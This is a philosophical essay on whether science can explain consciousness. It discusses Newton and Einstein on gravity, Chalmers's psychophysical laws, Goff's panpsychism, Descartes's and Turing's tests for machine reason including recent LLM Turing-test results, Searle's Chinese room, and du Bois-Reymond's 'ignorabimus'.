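The causal argument is therefore good, though its first premise rests on extrapolation and its second on a conviction that a determined epiphenomenalist can give up. It gives a physicalist more reason to identify pain with a brain process than their correlation alone does. But it considers only pain's role in causing the hand to move. The argument would work equally well if the same brain state had felt like a tickle or warmth and the person had still pulled away. Someone can accept that the pain from the candle was physical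 and still ask, as Levine did, why that brain state hurts.

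## Gravity and electromagnetism as changes in what counts as basic

Even if nobody can explain why a certain brain state hurts, scientists might discover a law linking that state to pain and accept the law without further explanation. Physicists did something similar with gravity and later with electromagnetism. They succeeded partly by changing what they asked of an explanation, or what they assumed the world contains, whereas the chemists and astronomers who studied starlight answered the question Comte had called hopeless.

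### Newton's law without a mechanism

Most leading scientists of the seventeenth century thought of the world as a machine whose parts affect one another only by touching. This view, the mechanical philosophy, also gave them a standard for judging whether they understood something. Galileo accepted an explanation only if a craftsman could in principle build a device that worked the same way. Descartes explained the planets' orbits by proposing that a whirling fluid carries them around the Sun.

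In 1687 Isaac Newton published a law of gravity that involves no such machinery. In modern notation it reads:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

F is the force with which two bodies attract each other, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between their centres, and G is a constant. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on a tree, so its acceleration towards the Earth should be 60², or 3,600, times smaller. The apple accelerates at 9.8 metres per second per second, so the Moon should accelerate at about 0.0027. Calculating the Moon's acceleration from the size and period of its orbit gives the same figure. The law also accounts for the tides and the motions of the planets, but it does not explain how the Earth pulls on the Moon across empty space.

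The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens called the idea of such an attraction absurd, and Leibniz accused Newton of bringing back the mysterious "sympathies" of medieval science. Newton largely agreed with them. He wrote that action at a distance was "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe in it, and he looked for a cause of gravity for the rest of his life. Meanwhile, he thought it enough that gravity exists and acts according to his law.

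The linguist Noam Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, argues that physicists then quietly lowered their goal from an intelligible world to intelligible theories. A student can understand Newton's law of gravitation and calculate with it without understanding how one body pulls another. In 1927 the philosopher Bertrand Russell dismissed the older goal as a mistake. Chomsky (2009), in *The Mysteries of Nature*, reports that Russell thought people would call a world of billiard balls "intelligible" only because it would never surprise them enough to reveal that they did not understand it.

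Chomsky concludes that nobody can state the traditional mind–body problem any more, because Newton destroyed the only clear concept of body. He also concludes that the explanatory gap between brain and experience is no special cause for worry, since physics continued despite a gap of the same kind. John Locke had already reasoned that if God could give matter the inconceivable power of gravity, God could also give it the power of thought. Charles Darwin later asked why thought should be "more wonderful than gravity".

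Chomsky draws his practical advice from the history of chemistry. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Black proposed that chemists accept chemical affinity as a first principle, as Newton had accepted gravity, and work out its laws before trying to explain it. By the time quantum mechanics united chemistry with physics, physics had changed radically, while chemistry had hardly changed. Chomsky suspects that brain science may likewise have to change before anyone can connect it with a theory of the mind.

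The claim that the problem cannot be stated seems too strong. A philosopher can ask, without defining body, whether experience follows from whatever physicists describe. The comparison with gravity is also imperfect. The Moon's motion needed explaining, and anyone who knows Newton's law and the present positions and speeds of the Earth, Moon and Sun can work out where the Moon will be next week. Nobody yet has a similar law for working out which brain states are painful.

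### What Einstein restored

Physicists did eventually learn more about how gravity works. In Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, completed in 1915, matter and energy curve the space and time around them, and falling bodies follow the straightest paths available. The central equation is:

G_μν = (8πG / c⁴) T_μν

The left side describes curvature at a place and time, the right side describes the energy, momentum and pressure there, and c is the speed of light. Each region affects only its neighbours, so a change in gravity spreads outwards no faster than light. In 2017 detectors picked up gravitational waves from two colliding neutron stars about 130 million light years away, and gamma rays from the collision arrived less than two seconds later.

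SelfAwarePatterns' *The mechanical philosophy and mysterianism* (2020) argues against Chomsky that Einstein's theory vindicated the mechanical philosophy, and that Newton faced only a temporary roadblock because he lacked the concepts to imagine the mechanism. This is half right, because Newton objected to one body acting on another with nothing in between, and Einstein found an intermediary. The philosopher David Hume had written that Newton returned nature's secrets to an obscurity "in which they ever did and ever will remain", but Hume was at least partly wrong about gravity.

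Curved spacetime does not meet Galileo's standard of understanding, because it is not a machine whose parts push one another and no craftsman could build a copy. Einstein's equation states how much curvature goes with a given amount of matter but does not explain why matter curves spacetime. Quantum mechanics has revived the old worry about action at a distance, since measurements on widely separated particles agree in ways that are hard to explain by local causes alone. Chomsky is right that physicists gave up Galileo's standard, but his suggestion that gravity may remain a permanent mystery is harder to defend.

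This history is encouraging for the study of the mind, because physicists used Newton's law of gravity for two centuries without a mechanism and still found a deeper theory. Scientists who accepted a basic law linking brain states to pain could also keep looking for a deeper explanation. Chomsky adds that human minds surely have limits, just as rats never learn to run a maze based on prime numbers. This is close to McGinn's idea of cognitive closure. It is plausible that we have such limits, but it doesn't follow that experience lies beyond them.

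### From the ether to the field

With gravity, physicists dropped a demand. With electromagnetism, they went further and added to their list of what the world basically contains.

In 1861 and 1862 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell pictured magnetism as the spinning of tiny cells in an invisible medium, the ether, with small particles rolling between them like ball bearings. From this model and some electrical measurements, he calculated that a disturbance should cross the medium at about 311,000 kilometres per second, close to the best measurement of the speed of light at the time, about 315,000. Maxwell concluded that light is an electromagnetic disturbance. A few years later he presented his equations without the cells and particles, though he still believed that a mechanical medium lay behind them. Physicists kept looking for this medium, but experiments failed to detect the Earth's motion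 through it. In 1905 Einstein found that he could do without it, and after that physicists treated the electromagnetic field as basic.

Chalmers models his science of experience on electromagnetism. He writes that Maxwell and others introduced electromagnetic charge and forces as new basic components of physics when mechanical explanations failed. This simplifies the history, since Charles-Augustin de Coulomb had measured the force between charges in 1785, and Maxwell himself never gave up on mechanics. But Chalmers is right about the outcome. Physicists now explain lightning and magnets by laws about charge and fields, and they do not explain charge mechanically. If experience does not follow from existing physics either, Chalmers thinks scientists should treat it as basic too and look for its laws.

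### What a law of experience would state

In *The Puzzle of Conscious Experience*, Chalmers (1995) proposes that a complete theory of the world has two parts. The first is the physical laws, which he leaves unchanged because he accepts causal closure. The second is a set of psychophysical laws, which specify which physical systems have experiences, which of their physical properties matter, and what experience each state produces. He proposes three principles and intends only the last to be basic.

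According to the principle of *structural coherence*, the structure of experience matches the structure of the information that the brain makes available for speech and action. For example, the colours people see vary along three dimensions (hue, saturation and brightness), and the visual system also analyses light along three axes. A scientist who knew how someone's brain processes colour could therefore work out which colours look alike to that person. But the scientist could not work out how red looks to them, because swapping how red and green look throughout would leave all the similarities unchanged.

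The principle of *organisational invariance* holds that two systems with the same detailed pattern of causes and effects have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. Chalmers argues for it by imagining that it is false. Suppose that replacing part of a woman's brain with silicon chips that do exactly the same job would turn her experience of red into one of blue. A surgeon installs the chips beside the original cells, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch alternates her experience between red and blue, but the rest of her brain works as before, so she keeps insisting, while paying full attention, that she sees a steady red. Chalmers finds this too absurd to believe. The argument is not quite a proof, since someone who thinks experience requires living cells could accept that she would be wrong about her own experience.

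Chalmers proposes, as a basic law, that some or all information has both a physical and an experiential aspect. If all information does, even a thermostat might have some very simple experience. He calls the proposal "more of an idea than a theory".

Scientists can test the first principle to some extent. People who lack one of the three kinds of colour-sensitive cone cell should see colours that vary in fewer ways, and in experiments they do need only two coloured lights, instead of three, to match any other colour. The second principle is harder to test, because a silicon copy of a person would report the same colours whether it experienced them or not.

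Psychophysical laws differ from charge in how they can be tested. Physicists can measure the charge on an oil drop by watching an electric field move it, because the drop would move differently if its charge were different. If the psychophysical laws were different but the physical laws were the same, every instrument reading and spoken report would be the same. Chalmers admits that theories of experience will never be conclusively testable, and he relies on each person's own experience, other people's reports, and simplicity. This evidence has some value, since anyone can reject a law that implies they feel nothing. It is weakest for creatures and machines very unlike us, where we would most want a law to guide us.

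The philosopher Nicholas Maxwell argues in *The Mind-Body Problem and Explanatory Dualism* (2000) that such laws would not explain anything. He supposes that there are ten billion distinct features of experience, each needing its own long postulate to describe all the brain processes that go with it. Adding these postulates to a simple, unified physics would produce a theory that predicts experiences but is too complicated to explain them. This is a good objection to a catalogue of separate laws, but it would be much weaker if a few general laws covered whole families of experiences, as structural coherence does for the similarities among colours. Nobody has found such laws for the qualities themselves.

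DeBrota and List (2026), in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, doubt that adding properties is the right kind of change. Even a description of the world that included every experience would be from no one's point of view. It would include the fact that Christian List sees a beige screen, but leave out what he expresses by saying "*I* am seeing a beige screen". They suggest that reality may include irreducibly first-personal facts. If so, scientists would have to give up or revise the basic assumption that there is a single, coherent world whose facts are the same for everyone.

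### Goff's argument about Galileo

The philosopher Philip Goff also wants to enlarge science, and he uses history to argue against the induction from past success. As he tells it in Scientific American's *Galileo’s Big Mistake*, people before Galileo thought that tomatoes really were red and that paprika really contained its spicy taste. Galileo wanted to describe matter entirely in mathematics, but no equation captures the taste of paprika. So he moved colours, tastes, smells and sounds into the mind of the perceiver. That left matter with only size, shape, location and motion, which mathematics can describe.

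Physics then succeeded enormously, but Goff argues that it did so because Galileo had excluded sensory qualities from it, and that its record is therefore no reason to expect it to explain them. In *Can Science Explain Consciousness?*, Goff acknowledges that this undermines the appeal to past success without proving that a physical explanation is impossible.

The neuroscientist Christof Koch accuses Goff of reading modern ideas into Galileo. Goff replies, in *Putting Consciousness First*, that historians of science commonly interpret Galileo this way, and that his own argument does not depend on what Galileo believed. The second reply is the important one, because the argument depends on what physicists went on to explain. With light and heat, they explained the waves and the moving molecules and left aside how things look and feel.

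Still, scientists may be able to return later to something they set aside at the start. Electric charge was not among the properties that Galileo attributed to matter, and physicists added it. Goff could answer that charge was easy to add because it is a quantity and can be detected in how things move. His case would then rest more on the difference between quantities and qualities than on history.

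Goff's argument about that difference is that a physical theory cannot express what red looks like, as anyone can confirm by trying to convey it to a colour-blind neuroscientist, and that a theory cannot explain what it cannot express. The second claim is open to the same doubt as Broad's argument about the smell of ammonia, since a neuroscientist might explain the experience of red under another description.

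Nicholas Maxwell reaches a similar view of physics without relying on Galileo. A complete physics would have to predict every later physical state of the world from an earlier one, but it could do so without mentioning how anything looks or feels. Omitting experience would therefore not be evidence that experience does not exist or is unintelligible. Together with Goff's history, this seriously weakens the induction for experience, but not for the mind's functions, because physical scientists have been explaining functions all along.

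### Physics as a description of structure

Structural realists make a related claim about physics as a whole. They hold that successful theories are right about the relations between things, but that claims about what those things are call for more caution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, John Worrall introduced the view into the current debate in 1989 to take account of both the miracle argument and the historical record of abandoned theories.

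Worrall's example is the French physicist Augustin Fresnel, who thought that light was a vibration in a solid ether. For one of the two polarisations of light, Fresnel found that a surface reflects this share:

R = sin²(i − r) / sin²(i + r)

Here i is the angle at which the light arrives and r is the angle at which it continues inside the material, both measured from a line perpendicular to the surface. For ordinary glass and light arriving at 45 degrees, R is about 9 per cent. Fresnel was wrong to think that light is a vibration in a solid ether, but his formula was right, and exactly the same formula follows from Maxwell's theory of the electromagnetic field.

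The philosopher James Ladyman distinguished two versions of structural realism in 1998. The epistemic version holds that science can tell us only about structure, while the ontic version holds that structure is all there is. Many philosophers trace the epistemic version to Bertrand Russell, although Elkind and Shipley argue that this misreads him.

In 1928 the mathematician M. H. A. Newman pointed out that if physicists knew only that *some* relation with a certain pattern holds among things, they would know almost nothing. Anyone can pair off twelve coins to match who is married to whom among twelve wedding guests, and the pairing reveals nothing about the coins except how many there are. Structural realists therefore usually say that physics describes real causal relations, not just any relations with the right form. Goff says this too, so Newman's objection has little force against his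 view.

Physicists characterise an electron's charge by how the electron attracts and repels other charged things, which they characterise in the same way. Goff compares this to knowing how the chess pieces move but not what they are made of. Russellian monists believe that the pieces are made of something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* divides their view into three claims: physics describes only structure and dynamics, some properties underlie that structure, and those same properties help to account for consciousness. Panpsychists of Goff's kind add that these underlying properties, which philosophers call quiddities, are themselves very simple experiences. On this view, charge is a form of experience, and physicists describe what it does.

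If experience is what the brain state is made of, experience moves the hand. This would remove the worry that, given causal closure, pain has no physical effects under Chalmers's laws. But William James's difficulty for epiphenomenalism remains, because with different quiddities and the same structure, the hand would still pull away from the candle even if the burn felt delightful.

*Dispositional and categorical properties, and Russellian Monism* quotes the philosopher Derk Pereboom on why people believe in quiddities. He says that many find it intuitive that a tendency to produce effects must rest on some property that is more than a tendency. Ontic structural realists do not share this intuition, and no experiment supports it. Even if quiddities exist, the only reason to think they are experiences is that experience is the one thing people seem to know from the inside, and they know it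 only in creatures with brains. Goff replies that treating quiddities as experiences gives the simplest theory that accounts for both experience and physics. Other Russellian monists suppose that quiddities are not experiences but can somehow produce them when they combine, though nobody can describe such properties.

### How could tiny experiences combine?

The most serious objection to panpsychism is the combination problem, which William James stated in 1890. He imagined twelve men standing close together, each thinking hard about one word of a twelve-word sentence. Nobody in the group is thinking of the whole sentence. Similarly, if every electron in a brain has some faint experience, panpsychists still have to explain why there is also a person who sees a sunset.

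A solution would have to show that a further subject follows from facts about the experiences of particles, just as the liquidity of water follows from facts about how its molecules move and attract one another. It does not seem to follow from any number of such facts, since one can conceive of all the particles having their experiences with nobody there to see the sunset. Panpsychists who argue from conceivability against physicalism can hardly ignore the same argument against their own view.

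The brain and experience also differ in structure. The particles in a brain form an immensely complicated arrangement, but nothing so complicated shows up in the experience of looking at a plain blue sky.

In *Putting Consciousness First*, Goff answers both difficulties by reversing the theory and suggesting that the basic experiences belong to the universe as a whole. A person's experience is a "thinned-out" version of the rich experience located in that person's head, much as someone could stop seeing the trees and birds around a lake and still see the lake. Goff reduces human experiences to basic ones but does not try to reduce the subjects who have them. On his view, subjects are strongly emergent, so no one could deduce their existence from the more basic facts.

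Goff thinks the combination problem is easier than the hard problem, but his own solution makes this doubtful. If new subjects appear under certain physical conditions and nothing more basic explains why, the law that governs their appearance looks much like one of Chalmers's psychophysical laws. The theory now accounts for how experience can have effects, but it still contains an unexplained law for when a person's mind comes into existence.

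### Would the enlarged science still be naturalistic?

The problem of defining "physical", which already affected causal closure, is known as Hempel's dilemma, after the philosopher Carl Hempel. Today's physics is incomplete, and nobody knows what a finished physics will contain. It might include experience, in which case Chalmers would be a physicalist.

Montero and Papineau's definition, "not irreducibly mental", avoids this result. By that standard, Chalmers and Goff both reject physicalism. Galen Strawson holds nearly the same view as Goff but calls it physicalism, because he takes experience to be part of the nature of matter. Goff regards this as a disagreement about words, and he seems to be right. Some Russellian monists also call their view physicalism, but because their quiddities underlie the whole physical world, not just experience, and so seem to qualify as physical properties.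 *Russellian Physicalism, Bare Structure, and Swapped Inscrutables* argues that quiddities with this wider role can still be tied to experience in a way that a physicalist should probably reject.

Whether these theories are naturalistic is a different question, because naturalism requires only that there be one natural world that science can study. Neither Chalmers nor Goff needs anything supernatural, but it is doubtful whether science can study what they propose. Physicists accepted fields and charge because they could measure their effects and make new predictions, such as radio waves. Panpsychism in its usual form predicts exactly what existing physics predicts. The neuroscientist Anil Seth objects that this makes it untestable. Goff replies that physicalism is untestable too, since both views go beyond the correlations that experiments reveal. His reply is fair, but it leaves the choice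 between them to simplicity and philosophical argument, which is not how physicists came to accept Maxwell's equations.

One version of panpsychism, which holds that conscious brains as wholes have causal powers of their own, would be easier to test. If it is true, particle physics alone would sometimes wrongly predict how the particles in a brain move. Goff considers this an open possibility because brain scanners are still crude, with each pixel of a typical image covering about 5.5 million nerve cells. The evidence for causal closure makes such errors unlikely, but neuroscientists could in principle find them.

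## Reason and language as work for a machine

Chalmers and Goff add experience to the basic contents of nature because they think existing physics cannot account for it. In 1637 René Descartes added a rational soul because he thought no arrangement of matter could reason or hold a conversation. He concluded that God must have created the soul separately. His puzzle was also about the mind, and machines now do much of what he thought they never could.

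### Descartes's two tests

Descartes, in *A Discourse on Method*, claimed that nobody could tell a well-made mechanical ape from a real one, but that a mechanical human would fail two tests. The first was conversation. A builder might make the machine ask what we want when we touch it in one place and cry out in pain when we touch it in another, but it could never arrange words to suit whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. The second was general competence. The machine might do some things better than people, as a clock keeps better time than we do, but it would fail at others, which would show that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge.

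Descartes argued that people can use reason on every occasion, whereas a mechanical organ needs "a particular arrangement for each particular action". A machine fit for every situation in life would therefore need more organs than it could hold. He called such a machine "morally impossible", which then meant impossible for all practical purposes, not contradictory.

Descartes was right about machines that have a separate part for each thing they do, but he assumed that all machines must work this way. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, strings of twenty words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even if only one string in a trillion made sense, a machine with a separate part for each sensible remark would need 10⁶⁸ parts.

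### Turing's universal machine

The English mathematician Alan Turing showed in 1936 that this assumption is false. He was working on a question of Hilbert's, whether some mechanical procedure could decide which mathematical statements are provable, so he needed an exact account of what a mechanical procedure is. He imagined a machine that moves along a tape divided into squares, each either blank or marked with a symbol. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states, and a fixed table determines each step:

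(state, symbol read) → (symbol to write, direction to move, next state)

A very short table can cover an unlimited number of cases. Suppose a number is written on the tape as a row of strokes, and the machine starts at the left end. It needs only two rules to add one to any number. The machine leaves each stroke alone and moves right, and when it reaches a blank square, it writes a stroke there and stops.

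Turing also found that a single machine can do the work of all the others. The table of any machine M is itself a list of symbols, so someone can write it on the tape. Turing designed a universal machine, U, that reads the table and carries out its instructions on whatever data x follow it:

U(table of M, x) = M(x)

U's mechanism never changes. To give it a new task, a programmer writes new symbols on the tape instead of building a new organ. Turing proved in the same paper that no such machine can always answer certain questions, including whether a given machine will ever stop, but nobody has shown that people can always answer them either.

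Descartes could have replied that each task still needs its own program, and that nobody could write a program for every situation. In 1950 Turing suggested building a machine that learns instead, and this is how engineers eventually succeeded. A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, starts by learning to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, which then uses the same numbers to reply on every subject.

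### What machines do now

In his 1950 paper, Turing also proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must decide which is the person. The game resembles Descartes's conversation test, though Descartes required only that the machine reply sensibly, not that it pass for a person.

For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), Jones and Bergen ran this game with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. Interrogators chatted with both witnesses at once on a split screen for up to five minutes. When GPT-4.5 was told to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, interrogators took it for the human in 73 per cent of games. They chose LLaMa-3.1-405B, given the same instructions, in 56 per cent. In a further experiment with fifteen-minute games, they chose LLaMa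 in 56 per cent again and the newer GPT-5 in 59 per cent.

These rates are weaker evidence of intelligence than they seem. Without the instructions about character, GPT-4.5 won only 36 per cent of games. GPT-4o, which also lacked them, won 21 per cent, no better than the 23 per cent won by ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. GPT-4o can answer far more questions than ELIZA, but many interrogators judged ELIZA to be the human because they did not expect an AI to be so rude or sarcastic. Most interrogators made small talk, and they tested knowledge or reasoning in only about 12 per cent of games. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

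Mathematics is a better test of reasoning because charm cannot make a bad proof valid. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. The result implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computer science. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. OpenAI also proved that access to random numbers adds no power to computers with very little memory.

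General competence is harder to assess, since a single failure counts against the machine and no machine yet copes with every situation. In *Unconscious by default?*, the cognitive scientist Fleming (2026) suggests exposing imitations of intelligence much as Descartes would have, for instance by showing that a chess program fails when someone adds a row to the board. But Descartes expected such failures because he thought every task needs its own organ. The same model can now converse, write programs and prove theorems, so that reason no longer holds.

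So at least one mechanism can converse and prove new theorems. This does not tell us how human brains do these things, just as Wöhler's synthesis of urea did not show how animals make it. A language model is trained on far more text than any child hears, and its way of learning may have little in common with ours.

The case strengthens the induction from past success, but only for the mind's functions. Some of those who doubted that science could explain experience had never shared Descartes's view of reason. Du Bois-Reymond, for example, thought that science would never explain sensation, but in 1880 he listed rational thought and the origin of language among the riddles it might solve.

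### The Chinese room

In 1980, John Searle argued that a computer could converse as well as a person without understanding the conversation. He imagined himself in a room with a rulebook in English and a supply of Chinese characters, which he could not read. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook and passes back the characters it prescribes, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle does everything that a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, because the program works only on the shapes of symbols. He still thought that a machine could understand, since he regarded the brain as a machine whose biology makes understanding possible.

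Many critics reply that Searle is only one component, and that the understanding might belong to the whole system of man, rulebook and notes. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still not know a word of Chinese. But his head might then contain two systems that share very little information. If someone asked him in Chinese for the capital of France, he would write the right answer without being able to say in English what the question was. Other critics would put the program in a robot, so that its word for tea is connected to cameras that detect tea and arms that pour it. Searle said that the camera signals would reach him as more meaningless symbols.

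Love (2026), in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*, recalls concluding as an undergraduate that our brains are the room in Searle's Chinese room argument. Nerve cells follow electrochemical rules, so anyone confident that the room doesn't understand Chinese should say the same of people. This is a serious problem for Searle. No single nerve cell understands Chinese, but a Chinese speaker does, so one component's lack of understanding cannot show that the whole doesn't understand. This objection doesn't settle whether the room understands Chinese.

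Good answers do not prove understanding either. Ned Block pointed out in 1981 that a machine could in principle pass Turing's test by looking up each reply in a huge list of stored conversations, and that such a machine would have no intelligence of its own. In practice, however, there are too many possible conversations to store, by the same arithmetic that supported Descartes. A program that answers well on an open-ended range of subjects must be using a more general method, so its answers are evidence about its abilities.

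The rest of the disagreement depends partly on what "understanding" means. Teachers normally say that students understand a theorem if they can explain it, find the mistake in a bad proof and use the method on a new problem. By that standard, a machine can understand some mathematics. Love uses the word to mean a felt grasp of something, and he thinks science cannot explain this for the same reason it cannot explain other experiences. In his sense of the word, asking whether a machine understands Chinese is another way of asking whether it has experiences.

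### Can a mechanism deliberate?

In *The Deliberation Taboo*, Quilty-Dunn and Krakauer (2026) complain that cognitive science neglects thinking in the ordinary sense of conscious, attentive deliberation. The field mostly studies operations that people can learn to perform automatically, such as detecting a stimulus or parsing a sentence. According to Love, they argue that any pattern of inference specified precisely enough to count as a mechanism could become automatic. Deliberation is by definition not automatic, so such a mechanism seems to leave out whatever makes thinking deliberative.

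Deliberation involves more than which steps someone follows. A child multiplying 17 by 24 for the first time has to attend to every step, while a practised clerk may follow the same steps with little thought. But a mechanism may explain that difference too. The child's steps might run slowly and one at a time, with each result available for checking, while the clerk's run together.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes such a mechanism, though not as a reply to them. It models deliberation as a long chain of thought, like the working that a language model writes out before it answers. Each step occupies a "global workspace", whose contents are available to many other processes. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat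 would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is five cents. On this account, both answers may be in the workspace at once, and deliberating is a learned habit of continuing the chain until one answer prevails. Rehearsing a string of digits competes with the chain, so people who do it while solving the problem should give the quick answer more often.

*Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning* instead divides deliberation into four functions, including controlling, generating and justifying a response. Researchers could look for a mechanism for each function. Neither account proves that people think this way, but both make it harder to believe that no mechanism could deliberate. Love replies that a process is deliberative because of how it feels to the person doing it. If so, deliberation raises the problem of experience again and is not a separate limit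 on explaining reason.

In *Perceptual consciousness probably did not evolve for model-based planning*, Krakauer and Quilty-Dunn also doubt that people ever plan unconsciously by trying out actions in a mental model of the world. Chess programs plan by trying out moves on a model of the board, and few people think these programs are conscious. Even if all such planning in humans is conscious, planning itself may not require consciousness.

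### Where intelligence ends and consciousness begins

In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Anil Seth, Ned Block and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi distinguish sharply between intelligence and consciousness, and conclude that AI running on silicon is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes. Fleming objects that their definition of intelligence, "doing, or performing functions", is so broad that it covers every ability a cognitive scientist could measure. A machine's abilities would then count only as more intelligence, however closely they resembled those that go with consciousness in people. Fleming thinks this rules out conscious AI by argument, before any experiment.

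Researchers have compared conscious with unconscious processing in humans and linked consciousness to functions such as making information available throughout the mind and monitoring one's own thinking. Fleming points out that people don't usually call these functions intelligence, and that scientists can test for them. He and the philosopher Nicholas Shea argue that experiments must settle whether these functions depend on biological details. They find it arbitrary to suspect such a dependence for consciousness but not for planning or imagination.

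Fleming is right that evidence about machines can hardly support a conclusion that no possible performance could count against. But the broad definition does not by itself rule out conscious machines. Chalmers also distinguishes experience from every function, yet he expects a silicon copy of a brain to have the same experiences as the original, because he thinks a law of nature connects experience to function. Seth, Block and Tononi therefore need their other arguments, that computation is not enough for consciousness and that it matters what a system is made of.

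Mitchell (2026), in *Could AI become conscious?*, accepts that intelligent behaviour can occur without experience and thinks that today's AI is probably not conscious. But Mitchell does not think this counts against future systems being conscious, and finds little evidence that consciousness requires any of the proposed biological features, such as metabolism. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, but allows that conscious AI becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. AI researchers are more confident than Seth. According to *AI and Consciousness*, 70 per cent of the 582 who answered a 2024 survey expected conscious AI by 2100.

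Fleming suspects that people will abandon the idea of a consciousness separate from all behaviour and function, as they abandoned the vital spark. Dennett made the same comparison, and it still needs an argument that experience consists of functions. The existence of machines that reason well doesn't show that it does, because Chalmers already counted reasoning among the functions a mechanism could perform.

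## Sensation and the claim that it can never be explained

Emil du Bois-Reymond told a meeting of German scientists and doctors in Leipzig on 14 August 1872 that science would never explain even the faintest pleasure or pain, and he promised them a proof. According to *Reconsidering the ignorabimus* (Pecere, 2020), he had no wish to belittle science. He was an atheist and an early Darwinist, had helped to found the study of electricity in living tissue, and was rector of the University of Berlin. He ended his speech with the word *Ignorabimus*, Latin for "we will not know", and Germans argued about it into the twentieth century.

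### What perfect knowledge of a brain would leave out

Du Bois-Reymond, in *Ignoramos et ignorabimus*, began with a strict idea of explanation. To explain a natural event is to trace it to atoms moving under fixed forces. Anyone who could do this perfectly for some object would have "astronomical knowledge" of it, and could calculate where its parts were or will be at any time, as astronomers do for the planets. Three positions of a particle at short, equal intervals are enough to find the force on it, because they give its acceleration:

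a = (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / Δt²

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the positions and Δt is the interval between them. Multiplying the acceleration a by the particle's mass gives the force.

Du Bois-Reymond thought that if we had astronomical knowledge of a muscle, we would understand why it contracts, and the only questions left would be what matter and force are. He thought the same of a gland, a growing plant and a fertilised egg. With such knowledge of a brain, he thought, we would understand the reflexes and the control of breathing, and could even tell which atoms move in which nerves when someone has a raging pain in the face. But we would find only matter in motion and still not understand why it hurts.

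Du Bois-Reymond asked his audience to imagine someone asleep without dreaming. Astronomical knowledge of the sleeper's body would explain the heartbeat, the breathing, the warmth and everything else about it. Once a faint image appears in a dream, that knowledge no longer explains everything. He chose a modest example on purpose, because he thought Mozart's mind was no more mysterious in this respect than the pain of the simplest animal, just as an athlete's best performance is no more puzzling than the twitch of one muscle.

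The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The most that scientists can ever know about a brain is how its atoms move and what forces act on them.
2. Motion can produce only more motion or stored energy, and the total energy never changes.
3. So sensation is not among the things that the motions produce, and nobody can understand from them why it occurs.
4. Therefore nobody will ever explain sensation by what happens in the brain.

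Du Bois-Reymond's appeal to energy is weaker than he thought. He compared a sensation produced by motion to a perpetual motion machine, since the sensation would be an effect that used up none of its cause's energy. This is a difficulty if pain is something extra that moving atoms produce, but not if pain is itself one of the motions, because its energy has then already been counted. Modern physicalists start from a similar premise, causal closure, and conclude that pain is physical.

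Without the appeal to energy, du Bois-Reymond's argument depends on his remark that it is "absolutely and forever inconceivable" that atoms of carbon and hydrogen should care how they lie and move. So the argument does assume that nobody could imagine what an explanation would be like. Driesch made the same kind of assumption when he ruled out a mechanical embryo. But unlike Comte, du Bois-Reymond gave a reason why further research would not help. He thought it would only add more facts about motion.

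Some of du Bois-Reymond's contemporaries attacked his idea of explanation instead. The socialist philosopher Joseph Dietzgen reported one such reply in 1878, by the botanist Carl von Nägeli. Nägeli observed that du Bois-Reymond counted only the mechanics of indivisible atoms as knowledge of nature, but also held that no such atoms exist. By that standard nobody knows anything about nature, so du Bois-Reymond had ruled out science altogether rather than found its limits. This is a fair objection to his definition, but it doesn't remove the contrast between muscle and brain. Whatever matter turns out to be, a muscle's contraction follows from the motions of its parts, while pain does not seem to follow from the motions of the brain's parts.

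Others, including the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, thought the limit came from a narrow, mechanical picture of science that later discoveries might replace. Physicists did replace it, with fields and quantum mechanics, but nothing in the newer physics has yet made pain easier to derive. Du Bois-Reymond had expected new forces, but he thought any future theory would use the same mathematical method.

### Inexplicable but perhaps still physical

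Du Bois-Reymond leaned towards the view that material conditions produce the mind. But he insisted that whether we can understand the mind from those conditions is "a very different question", and his answer to it was no. He imagined someone assembling a copy of Julius Caesar at the Rubicon, with every atom in its place and moving at the right speed. The copy, he said, would have Caesar's sensations, ambitions and memories, but its maker would still not understand how the atoms gave rise to them.

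Du Bois-Reymond also defended the zoologist Carl Vogt, who had scandalised Germans by writing that thought is to the brain what bile is to the liver or urine to the kidneys. Du Bois-Reymond saw nothing wrong in calling thought a product of the brain, since physiologists do not rank organs by dignity. He thought Vogt's mistake was to suggest that we can understand thought from the structure of the brain as we can understand a secretion from the structure of a gland.

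Many people missed this distinction. Some Christian writers welcomed the lecture as a confession that science was weak. In an interview with Richardson, *Emil du Bois-Reymond & Ignorance in Science*, the historian Gabriel Finkelstein explains that critics took the lecture for an attack on reason in general. The biologist Ernst Haeckel accused du Bois-Reymond of being in league with the Vatican.

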